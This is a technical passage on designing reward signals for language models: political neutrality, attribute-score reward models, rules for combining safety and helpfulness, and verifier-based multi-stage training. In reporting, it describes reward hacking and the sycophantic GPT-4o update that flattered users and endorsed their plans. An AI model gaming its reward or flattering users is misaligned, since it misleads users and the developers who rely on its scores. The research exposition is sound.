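A summary of both sides would avoid that, if people accept it. Stray and colleagues tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues on which opinion is closely divided. They adapted questions about these issues from Reddit. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then read one AI response to a question about it and rated how far they approved of the response. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Five language models supplied their default responses. GPT-5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced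 one containing a short paragraph from each perspective.

| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Stray and colleagues use these approval scores to define neutrality. They first exclude any response if an alternative is more popular with one side and no less popular with the other. Of the remaining responses, the neutral one has the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores. The balanced response met this definition on 60% of the issues. Grok's default response got nearly equal approval from the two sides but usually failed the first condition, because some other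 response pleased both sides more.

The averages don't show how strongly some participants objected. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower (on a 100-point scale) for the balanced response than for the conservative one. Some participants didn't want a summary of both sides, including one who thought school vouchers had only one side.

Comparisons leave out how strong a preference is, and the approval scores also show how this can change which response a reward model ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators are on the liberal side. The balanced response would then have an average approval of 0.69 and the liberal one 0.64. The liberal response would have the higher average only if more than 78% of annotators were on that side. But if every annotator preferred their own side's response to the balanced one, even slightly, a 60% liberal majority would be enough for the liberal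 response to win 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the Bradley-Terry model would rank it first. Each participant rated only one response per issue, so the survey doesn't show how many people would choose this way.

Approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, asking about a carbon tax, for example, rather than whether the climate is changing. But an argument over the minimum wage is partly factual, and a response that gives each side a paragraph could devote as much space to a poorly supported claim as to a well-supported one. The researchers hypothesize that having to satisfy opponents will discourage false claims.

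The remaining option is to refuse to take sides. A model can do this by declining to discuss an issue such as abortion, which shows no slant but doesn't help anyone understand the issue. Stray and colleagues note that a refusal doesn't necessarily win much approval. A model can also explain the arguments without giving its own opinion, which in practice is close to the balanced response.

### Rules that developers write

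Anthropic relies on written rules for this choice. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train its model Claude to give responses that fit a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking a side. Claude also receives instructions to this effect at the start of every conversation on Anthropic's website. In a 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic adds that Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended values, contains the principle of treating political viewpoints equally.

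On these questions, the reward measures how well a response fits a text the company wrote. The 2025 post doesn't describe annotators voting on what counts as balanced. In Coyne's terms, Anthropic extends its own judgment, whereas he would give a representative panel authority over political controversies. Even with written rules, ordinary comparisons could influence the model. If a developer also trains it against a reward model that leans left, the two rewards could favor different responses.

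OpenAI also has a public rulebook, the Model Spec. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites the Spec's section "Seek the truth together" and a test for political bias that OpenAI published in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Having a rule and a test doesn't show how much either of them, or comparisons, contributed to the improvement.

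Developers have a commercial reason to publish such rules. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Anthropic says it began training for even-handedness in early 2024, before the order.

To test the results, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was using its own model to judge its own models, although GPT-5's judgments matched Sonnet 4.5's on 92% of a sample. The Claude models also had their usual written instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

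Stray and colleagues later found that liberals approved of the default responses of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, more than conservatives did. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one side when answering an open question.

Someone also has to decide when the rules apply. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". As with the minimum wage, people may dispute whether such a consensus exists, and a developer who gets this wrong could present a settled fact as a matter of opinion, or the reverse. But people outside the company can read a written rule and object to it. One of Anthropic's traits for Claude is that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives, and anyone who thinks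 a good adviser sometimes should do this can object. The same policy would be much harder to find and dispute in thousands of annotators' choices.

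## Separate scores for separate qualities

Developers can also make trade-offs explicit by collecting a separate judgment of each quality, as Coyne recommends. An annotator who sees the right dose in a rambling paragraph and the wrong dose in a tidy table then doesn't have to choose between them. The paragraph might get 4 out of 4 for correctness and 1 for layout, while the table gets 0 for correctness and 4 for layout. A model learns to predict an *attribute score* for each quality, and someone decides afterwards how much weight each score gets.

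The usual training method is regression. If *a*(*x*, *y*) is the list of predicted scores and **r** is the list of ratings, training minimises the squared difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|a(x,y) - \mathbf{r}\big\|^2$$

The best prediction under this loss is the average rating. If three of four annotators miss a wrong dose and rate the answer 4 for correctness, and the fourth rates it 0, the best prediction is 3. Rating the qualities separately keeps layout from affecting that score, at least in principle, but it doesn't help annotators spot the error.

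Ratings have a fixed scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out in HelpSteer2-Preference that a predicted helpfulness of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, whereas one of their Bradley-Terry models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

### How ArmoRM gets from ratings to one number

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the attribute scores have to be combined again. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that learns how to combine them.

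They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that several of them had earlier helped to train on ordinary comparisons. They froze this network and used it only to turn each prompt and response into a list of features. They then fitted 19 linear regressions to these features, one per attribute, using ratings from eight public datasets rescaled from 0 to 1. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, code readability and a yes-or-no judgment of safety. No dataset covers all 19, so each regression is fitted only to the responses rated for its attribute.

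Some attributes nearly duplicate each other. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept "correctness" in one dataset separate from "truthfulness" in another, because American annotators had rated correctness and GPT-4 had rated truthfulness.

Most of the scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so the next step subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

$$a_i' = a_i - \lambda_i\, a_{\text{verbosity}}$$

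The researchers chose each λ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. (This takes away the reward for padding, but probably also some of the credit for answers that are long because they are complete.)

Finally, a small network called the gating layer reads the features of the prompt and outputs 19 weights *g*, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum:

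$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, a_i'(x,y)$$

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so it applies the same weights to every response to that prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt is likely to elicit a dangerous answer, and helpfulness to matter most when a user asks for help with mathematics.

However, they didn't give the gate such a rule. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of overall preferences and kept the rest of the model frozen. The gate therefore learns whichever weights best predict the preferred response, and the trade-off made in pooled comparisons returns at this step.

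In the earlier example, correctness added 0.41 to the reward and good formatting added 1.10. If each quality scores either 0 or 1, a gate fitted to these choices gives correctness a weight of 27% and format 73%, with the total multiplied by 1.5. (ArmoRM also learns such a multiplier.) The well-formatted wrong answer still beats the badly formatted correct one two times in three, as it did under the pooled score, but a developer can now see the 27% weight and change it.

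On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM beat the Bradley-Terry model by 11.7 points on difficult chat and 10.9 on reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower on easy chat. It's hard to say how much of the difference came from separating the qualities, because ArmoRM also learned from about 585,000 rated examples and a million comparisons, and the paper doesn't compare the gate with fixed weights or with ordinary training on the same data.

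### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a fairer comparison because its annotators both rated five attributes of each response and said which response they preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
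| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry loss scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression first, then the scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

The researchers conclude that the format of the labels matters little, provided the loss uses all the information in them. Learning five attributes didn't make the reward model better at picking the preferred response. It scored 0.6 points lower than with helpfulness alone, which would be about 18 of the benchmark's 2,985 items if all items counted equally.

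This is weaker evidence against attribute scores than it might seem. HelpSteer2's ratings of correctness and helpfulness were nearly identical, so scoring them separately could add little information. RewardBench also uses only one verdict per pair, so a model gets no credit for scoring accuracy and tone separately.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also see an advantage in the single helpfulness score, since nobody has to weigh five attributes that might conflict. But annotators who rate overall helpfulness have already weighed them in their heads.

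Using ratings first and preferences second worked best, probably because each contains information the other lacks. A five-point scale is coarse, and when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases.

### Training both kinds of score together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, train the two kinds of score at the same time. One network turns the prompt and response into features, and two small output layers use them. One layer gives a pooled score *s* and the other gives the attribute scores *a*. The loss adds the two familiar losses together:

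$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\,\big\|a(x,y)-\mathbf{r}\big\|^2$$

The comparisons and the ratings can concern different prompts, which is convenient because comparisons are much more plentiful.

The researchers wanted to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a language model raises its score without giving better answers. They were especially interested in *distribution shift*, where the prompts used for optimisation come from a different source than the reward model's training data. They built reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, training them on Skywork's comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings. They then optimised on prompts from the Unified-Feedback collection, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses. They judged the results with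 a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

An earlier method, ODIN, scores quality and length separately. With ODIN, the judge's scores rose a little when the researchers picked the best of many responses but fell under reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a pooled model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. The average beat ODIN in both settings but did worse than an ordinary pooled score when picking among responses. The researchers blame the weak attribute model for this. The jointly trained model did best in both settings.

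The reward model did about as well with its pooled score alone, so the attribute ratings seem to have helped by improving the features that both layers share. This is evidence for collecting attribute ratings, but it doesn't show that developers need to keep the scores separate during optimisation.

The size of the benefit depends on the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking under the same shift, though the joint model still did better. The judge was also a pooled preference model, so its scores measure agreement with preferences on the new prompts, not whether answers became more accurate.

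Joint training also improved the attribute scores. On RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately, the average of the Mistral model's attribute scores was higher for the right response 52.0% of the time when the scores were trained alone, little better than guessing, and 64.4% when they were trained jointly with 40,000 comparisons. The paper's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one rests on a 0.2-point difference on RewardBench, 89.0 against 88.8. For that comparison, Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a gate like ArmoRM's and trained the gate on overall preferences.

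They prove that, under certain assumptions, a high pooled score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The main assumption is that attribute ratings, taken together, tend to be higher for responses that people prefer. This guarantee is of limited use here, because a coherent, clear and detailed answer could meet the minimum average while giving the wrong dose.

### Looking for qualities in pooled comparisons

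Attribute ratings are expensive. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to recover several scores from ordinary comparisons instead. For each pair, they take the features φ of the chosen response and subtract those of the rejected one:

$$z = \phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[z z^{\top}\big]$$

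Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each direction *w* defines a score, *w*ᵀφ(*x*, *y*). A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gives 2,048 such scores, and the researchers used the first 100.

The method adapts to a new user by measuring how well each component predicts a few of that user's comparisons, then giving more weight to components with a lower loss. In one test, it adapted to qualities such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, using five comparisons at a time. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% with a single score to 90.0% with the components.

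But weighting 100 random directions the same way reached 84.8%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from having many scores and a few comparisons for choosing among them. The components were clearly better than random directions, but this isn't strong evidence that they match qualities people would recognise.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Reversing a label turns *z* into −*z*, which leaves *zz*ᵀ unchanged, so Σ is the same whichever response each annotator preferred. The components describe how the paired responses differ, and preferences enter only through the features (which came from existing reward models in the main experiments) and the later weighting. The decomposition doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so Luo and colleagues have to consider both signs.

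A component can also mix several qualities, so there may be no component for correctness alone. Suppose two features measure correctness and length, vary equally, and have a correlation of 0.5 because correct answers tend to be longer. The first component is then correctness plus length, which accounts for 75% of the variation, and the second is correctness minus length, which accounts for 25%. If unsafe doses are rare in the data, the difference between safe and unsafe doses may contribute so little variation that it doesn't appear among the first 100 components.

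A further problem with moral qualities is that someone has to decide what each component means. A component that separates blunt answers from gentle ones might reflect honesty, rudeness or just sentence length, and nobody can tell which from the mathematics alone. Luo and colleagues didn't examine every component by hand, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

### Rules for recombining scores

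A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, a_i$$

ArmoRM lets the weights vary with the prompt, but for any one prompt the score is still a weighted sum with fixed weights. A high enough style score can therefore offset any error.

A *threshold* prevents that. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes, because the two can conflict and one model may struggle to judge both. If *R*_s is the safety score and *R*_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, then the reward is:

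$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The combined reward ranks sufficiently safe responses to an ordinary prompt by helpfulness, but ignores helpfulness on a risky prompt. Oddly, a safe but useless response to an ordinary prompt, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, gets a lower reward than an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.10.

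Each of Meta's two reward models was more accurate on the quality it was trained to score, but the margin was small for safety. The helpfulness model matched annotators on 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On safety comparisons, the safety model matched them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. These results don't include a single model trained for both purposes, so they can't show that separate models are better than a pooled one. Meta also included some helpfulness data in the safety model's training set, about 10% of the total, which made the model more accurate when both responses were safe.

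Meta settled some of the trade-off before training by leaving out every safety comparison in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. It reasoned that people would prefer safer responses anyway.

A *constraint* limits the average amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model *r* on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model *c* on judgments of harm, then looks for the language model π that solves:

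$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

In practice, training maximises *r* − λ(*c* − *d*), with the same KL penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the multiplier λ changes during training, rising while the average cost exceeds the limit *d* and falling when it is below the limit. The objective is a weighted sum at any moment, but the developer chooses how much harm to allow and training finds the weight.

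An average can hide a few terrible answers among thousands of harmless ones. A model that meets the limit in training may also exceed it once finished, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

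The last rule is *strict priority* for correctness. The more correct response always wins, and style matters only when two responses are equally correct:

$$A \succ B \quad\text{if}\quad c_A > c_B, \;\text{ or }\; c_A = c_B \text{ and } s_A > s_B$$

Here *c* is the correctness score and *s* the style score. Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so style would hardly ever matter. A developer could treat correctness scores within 0.05 of each other as tied, but then preferences can form a cycle. If three responses have correctness scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 and each has better style than the one before, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. No single reward can represent these preferences. Sorting correctness scores into a few bands avoids the cycle but treats two nearly identical scores differently when they fall on either side of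 a boundary. Where a program can check answers, correctness is pass or fail and this problem doesn't arise.

To see how much the rule matters, take three answers to the paracetamol question:

| Answer | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A: the right limit and all the warnings, in a curt and cluttered reply | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B: the right limit in a readable reply that omits a warning about liver disease | 0.80 | 0.60 |
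| C: 8 grams, in a beautifully written reply | 0.10 | 1.00 |

All the rules below use these same six scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 27% correctness and 73% style | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.76 | C |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | B |
| Threshold: correctness of at least 0.5, then style | 0.30 | 0.60 | Excluded | B |
| Strict priority for correctness | First | Second | Third | A |

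With a limit on errors, the winner depends on λ. If error is measured as one minus correctness, C wins when λ is below about 0.57, B wins from there up to 2, and A wins above 2. The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so the winner on this prompt could depend on how many errors the language model makes on others.

Giving accuracy strict priority over clarity seems sensible for doses but would be a poor rule for recipes. It would rank a barely readable recipe that lists 18 minutes for cooking lentils above a clear one that lists 20, if 18 were slightly more accurate.

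### Adding a reward signal

The weights can also shift without anyone meaning to change them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

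OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, involving thumbs ratings, memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The account doesn't include the signals' weights or a test that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

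Additions that look harmless could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1.0 lower than an honest one on the main signal, 0.6 higher on a second signal and 0.5 higher on a third. If only one of the extra signals is added, the honest answer still has the higher total, by 0.4 or 0.5. If both are added, the flattering answer comes out ahead by 0.1, although the main signal is unchanged. Setting a minimum honesty score, or ranking answers by honesty first, would have prevented this, provided that the honesty score could detect flattery.

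The thumbs-up signal added another pooled judgment to the rest, since users may press the button because an answer was correct, friendly or on their side.

### Overlapping qualities and disputed weights

One objection to attribute scores is that annotators let one quality affect their rating of another, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked answers as less factual when they were only off topic. If a confident tone raises the correctness rating, the correctness score partly measures style even before developers weight the scores. Developers could reduce this effect by having pharmacists rate the dose and ordinary users rate the tone.

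Even without a halo effect, good answers tend to be good in several ways, so the attributes are correlated. This makes learned weights harder to interpret. If helpfulness and correctness scores are almost identical in the data, a gate that gives helpfulness a weight of 30% and correctness 0% will predict preferences about as well as one that gives each 15%. Someone who saw the zero might wrongly conclude that the reward ignored errors. The difference between the two sets of weights would matter more during optimisation, when the language model may find answers that seem helpful but are wrong.

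Separate ratings also do not resolve disagreement about a single quality. Annotators differ over what counts as harmful, and a regression on their ratings predicts the average view. On the death penalty, a harm score would hide a moral dispute much as a pooled score does, though a developer would at least know which score to look at.

Someone then has to choose the weights, threshold or limit, because ratings for correctness and style, however many there are, don't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. With ArmoRM's gate, whoever made the overall comparisons makes that choice, while Meta made the choice itself. Critics can fairly say that attribute scores only move the value judgment elsewhere.

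Making the weights explicit is still useful because people can inspect and contest them. Pooled comparisons contain weights too, but finding them takes an experiment like RM-Bench. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length, which a developer could correct directly. A pharmacist who learned that layout counted for 73% of the score on questions about doses could object to that weight. With a gate, the weights change from prompt to prompt, so she would need to see them for many medical questions. She could do this with ArmoRM, because its developers released the model, but not with a private commercial reward model.

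## Separate reward sources for separate kinds of task

For some prompts, developers don't need anybody's opinion of the answer. If someone arranges the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 at random into a four-digit number, the probability that the number is odd is 3/4, and a program can check whether a language model's final answer matches. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks a response against a reference answer or a test. The simplest kind gives the reward

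$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches the reference answer } a(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Developers commonly use verifiers for mathematics and code, and a reward model for open conversation.

With a verifier, the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is always 1, however many annotators would have missed the error. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a correct dose that 60% of annotators chose ended up 58 times as likely as the wrong one. With a verifier, it would be about 22,000 times as likely.

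### A recipe in five stages

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters this way. NVIDIA started from Qwen base models, trained them to imitate written examples, and then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own prompts and reward. The table gives the scores after each stage for the 8-billion-parameter model, which can either answer at once or reason at length first.

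| Stage | Source of the reward | Conversation (ArenaHard) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| 1. Preferences | A reward model | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| 2. Instruction following | A program that checks constraints such as a word limit | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
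| 3. Mathematics | A program that compares the final answer with a reference | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| 4. Programming | Tests, all of which the code must pass | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| 5. Software repair | Mostly a language model that compares the fix with a human programmer's | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The reward model in the first stage is still pooled. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 82,000 comparisons, taken partly from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference, which cover general requests, science, code and several languages. In other pairs, the rejected response answers a slightly different question from the user's. No stage deals specifically with contested moral or political questions. The method separates tasks a program can check from all others, so the same reward model would score a soup recipe, an argument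 about the death penalty and a factual claim without a reference answer.

The researchers kept mathematics and competitive programming out of the first stage's prompts, even though the reward model had learned from comparisons in science and code. In an early experiment that included mathematics prompts, performance on AIME 2025 fell by 2%.

Yet the preference stage raised the programming score by 10.5 points without using any programming prompts, more than twice the 4.1 points that the programming stage added. The researchers attribute this gain to the reward model penalising rambling and repetition, which led the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit more often. The preference stage also lowered the score for precise instructions by 20.7 points, but the second stage then raised it by more than that.

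Later stages did little damage to what the model had already learned. The researchers suggest that this is because the model trains on its own responses, so useful behaviour from earlier stages keeps appearing and being rewarded, and because most of the rewards favour similar things. They also report much worse results when they reversed the first two stages. But the table covers only one model trained in one order, so it can't show whether mixing all the prompts together, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did, would have been worse. Part of the case for stages is practical. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, whereas checking one batch of code took 1,172 seconds before the researchers reorganised the process and 416 seconds afterwards.

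The second stage also shows what a narrow verifier misses. A badly written summary gets full marks if it stays under 300 words. For models that always reason before answering, Wang, Lee and colleagues therefore combined the verifier with the reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response obeys the instructions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *z* is the reward model's score, normalised within the group as in GRPO. A summary within the limit gets a reward of 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. A summary of 301 words gets zero, however well written it is. Following the instructions therefore takes strict priority over general quality.

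### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained on mathematics with a verifier differs from one trained on conversation with a reward model in two ways, its prompts and its reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from three collections:

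- competition mathematics
- questions from the web with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering
- open-ended chat requests, of which only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics

A program checked the mathematics answers, and a small language model compared answers to the web questions with reference answers. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was never given a reference answer. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and MBPP tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversation, where another language model judges the answers.

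| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
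| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half web, half chat | Verifier for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 72.9 |

Training on chat prompts with a reward model worked almost as well on MATH500 as training on mathematics with a verifier. The verifier had a small advantage on the harder AIME problems and a somewhat larger one in programming. The reward model had a much bigger advantage in conversation, and it grew as the prompts became more open-ended. Longer answers don't explain that advantage. AlpacaEval's score adjusts for length, and when Yin and colleagues adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting, the model trained on chat still led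 the one trained on verified mathematics by 77.0 to 62.8.

One pooled reward model taught both skills, which seems to count against separate reward sources. But Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode some correctness. That is likely for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose builders had annotators check facts and run code. Yin and colleagues also tried two smaller reward models, which gave similar mathematics scores, but both had learned from the same preference data.

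Perhaps the training also mostly brought out what the base model could already do. After one pass through the prompts, four of the models scored between 75.6 and 77.2 on MATH500, whatever their prompts and reward. Training on verified mathematics nearly doubled the AIME score for a single attempt, but with 32 attempts at each problem, the share solved at least once rose only from 33.3% to 38.9%, or five more of the 90 problems. None of the four versions trained from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved much on MATH500. They scored between 42.6 and 47.8, compared with 43.6 for the original. If almost any sensible reward can draw out existing ability, the comparison is weak evidence of which reward is better for teaching mathematics that a model doesn't know.

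(The gains do seem to come from better reasoning. On MATH500, errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to around 20%, while correct solutions in the wrong format were rare throughout.)

### Mixing the rewards, or using them in turn

The closest thing to a direct test of separation is a comparison of two runs that were half mathematics and half chat. Compared with using the reward model on both halves, using a verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.0 to 46.5. Repeating the reward-model run with only the random seed changed gave 80.6 on MATH500 and 52.5 on AlpacaEval. The mathematics gain could therefore easily be chance, but the AlpacaEval loss is much larger than the difference between the two reward-model runs. The Arena-Hard score, however, hardly fell.

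The comparison also changes more than the source of the mathematics reward. A verifier's rewards run from 0 to 1, while a reward model's can cover a much wider range, so Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the runs that used both. If two chat answers scored 24 and 14, the gap between them would be ten times the gap between a right and a wrong mathematics answer without the division, and half of it with the division. The divisor therefore sets how much good conversation counts relative to correct mathematics, like a weight in a weighted sum, and a smaller divisor might have preserved more of the AlpacaEval score. Normalising within groups, as GRPO does, would avoid the need for a divisor but would also magnify slight preferences.

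Developers can also apply the rewards one after the other, as NVIDIA did:

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a verifier | Chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with a reward model | Mathematics with a verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web with a verifier | Chat with a reward model | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat with a reward model | Web with a verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

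MATH500 scores were higher when the verifier stage came first, and AlpacaEval scores were higher when the chat stage came first, the opposite of what one would expect if the second stage overwrote the first. Arena-Hard doesn't follow this pattern, and the difference on MATH500 was tiny with web prompts. The two-stage runs also had twice as much training as the single-stage ones, so separating the rewards may not explain their higher scores. NVIDIA's order, with preferences before mathematics, came from models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens, while Yin and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens in training.

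The main pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval after chat training, and 82.4 and 35.6 after training on verified mathematics. It also held when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, although the 4-billion-parameter model's lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. Both judges are language models, so the size of the advantage in conversation is much less certain than its direction. Training on 5,000 prompts also doesn't show what happens in longer training, when a language model has more time to learn to exploit weaknesses in a reward model.

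### A stronger and a weaker reward model

How well a reward model can replace a verifier should depend on the reward model. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained language models to write out their reasoning before answering chat requests, with a reward model scoring only the final answer. They repeated one experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three reward models, including ArmoRM, which combines 19 attribute scores.

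| Reward model | Average on three conversation tests | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Obscure facts (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 11.5 | 61.1 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 14.8 | 54.6 | 32.6 |
| An earlier Skywork model | 35.4 | 61.7 | 30.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 33.7 |

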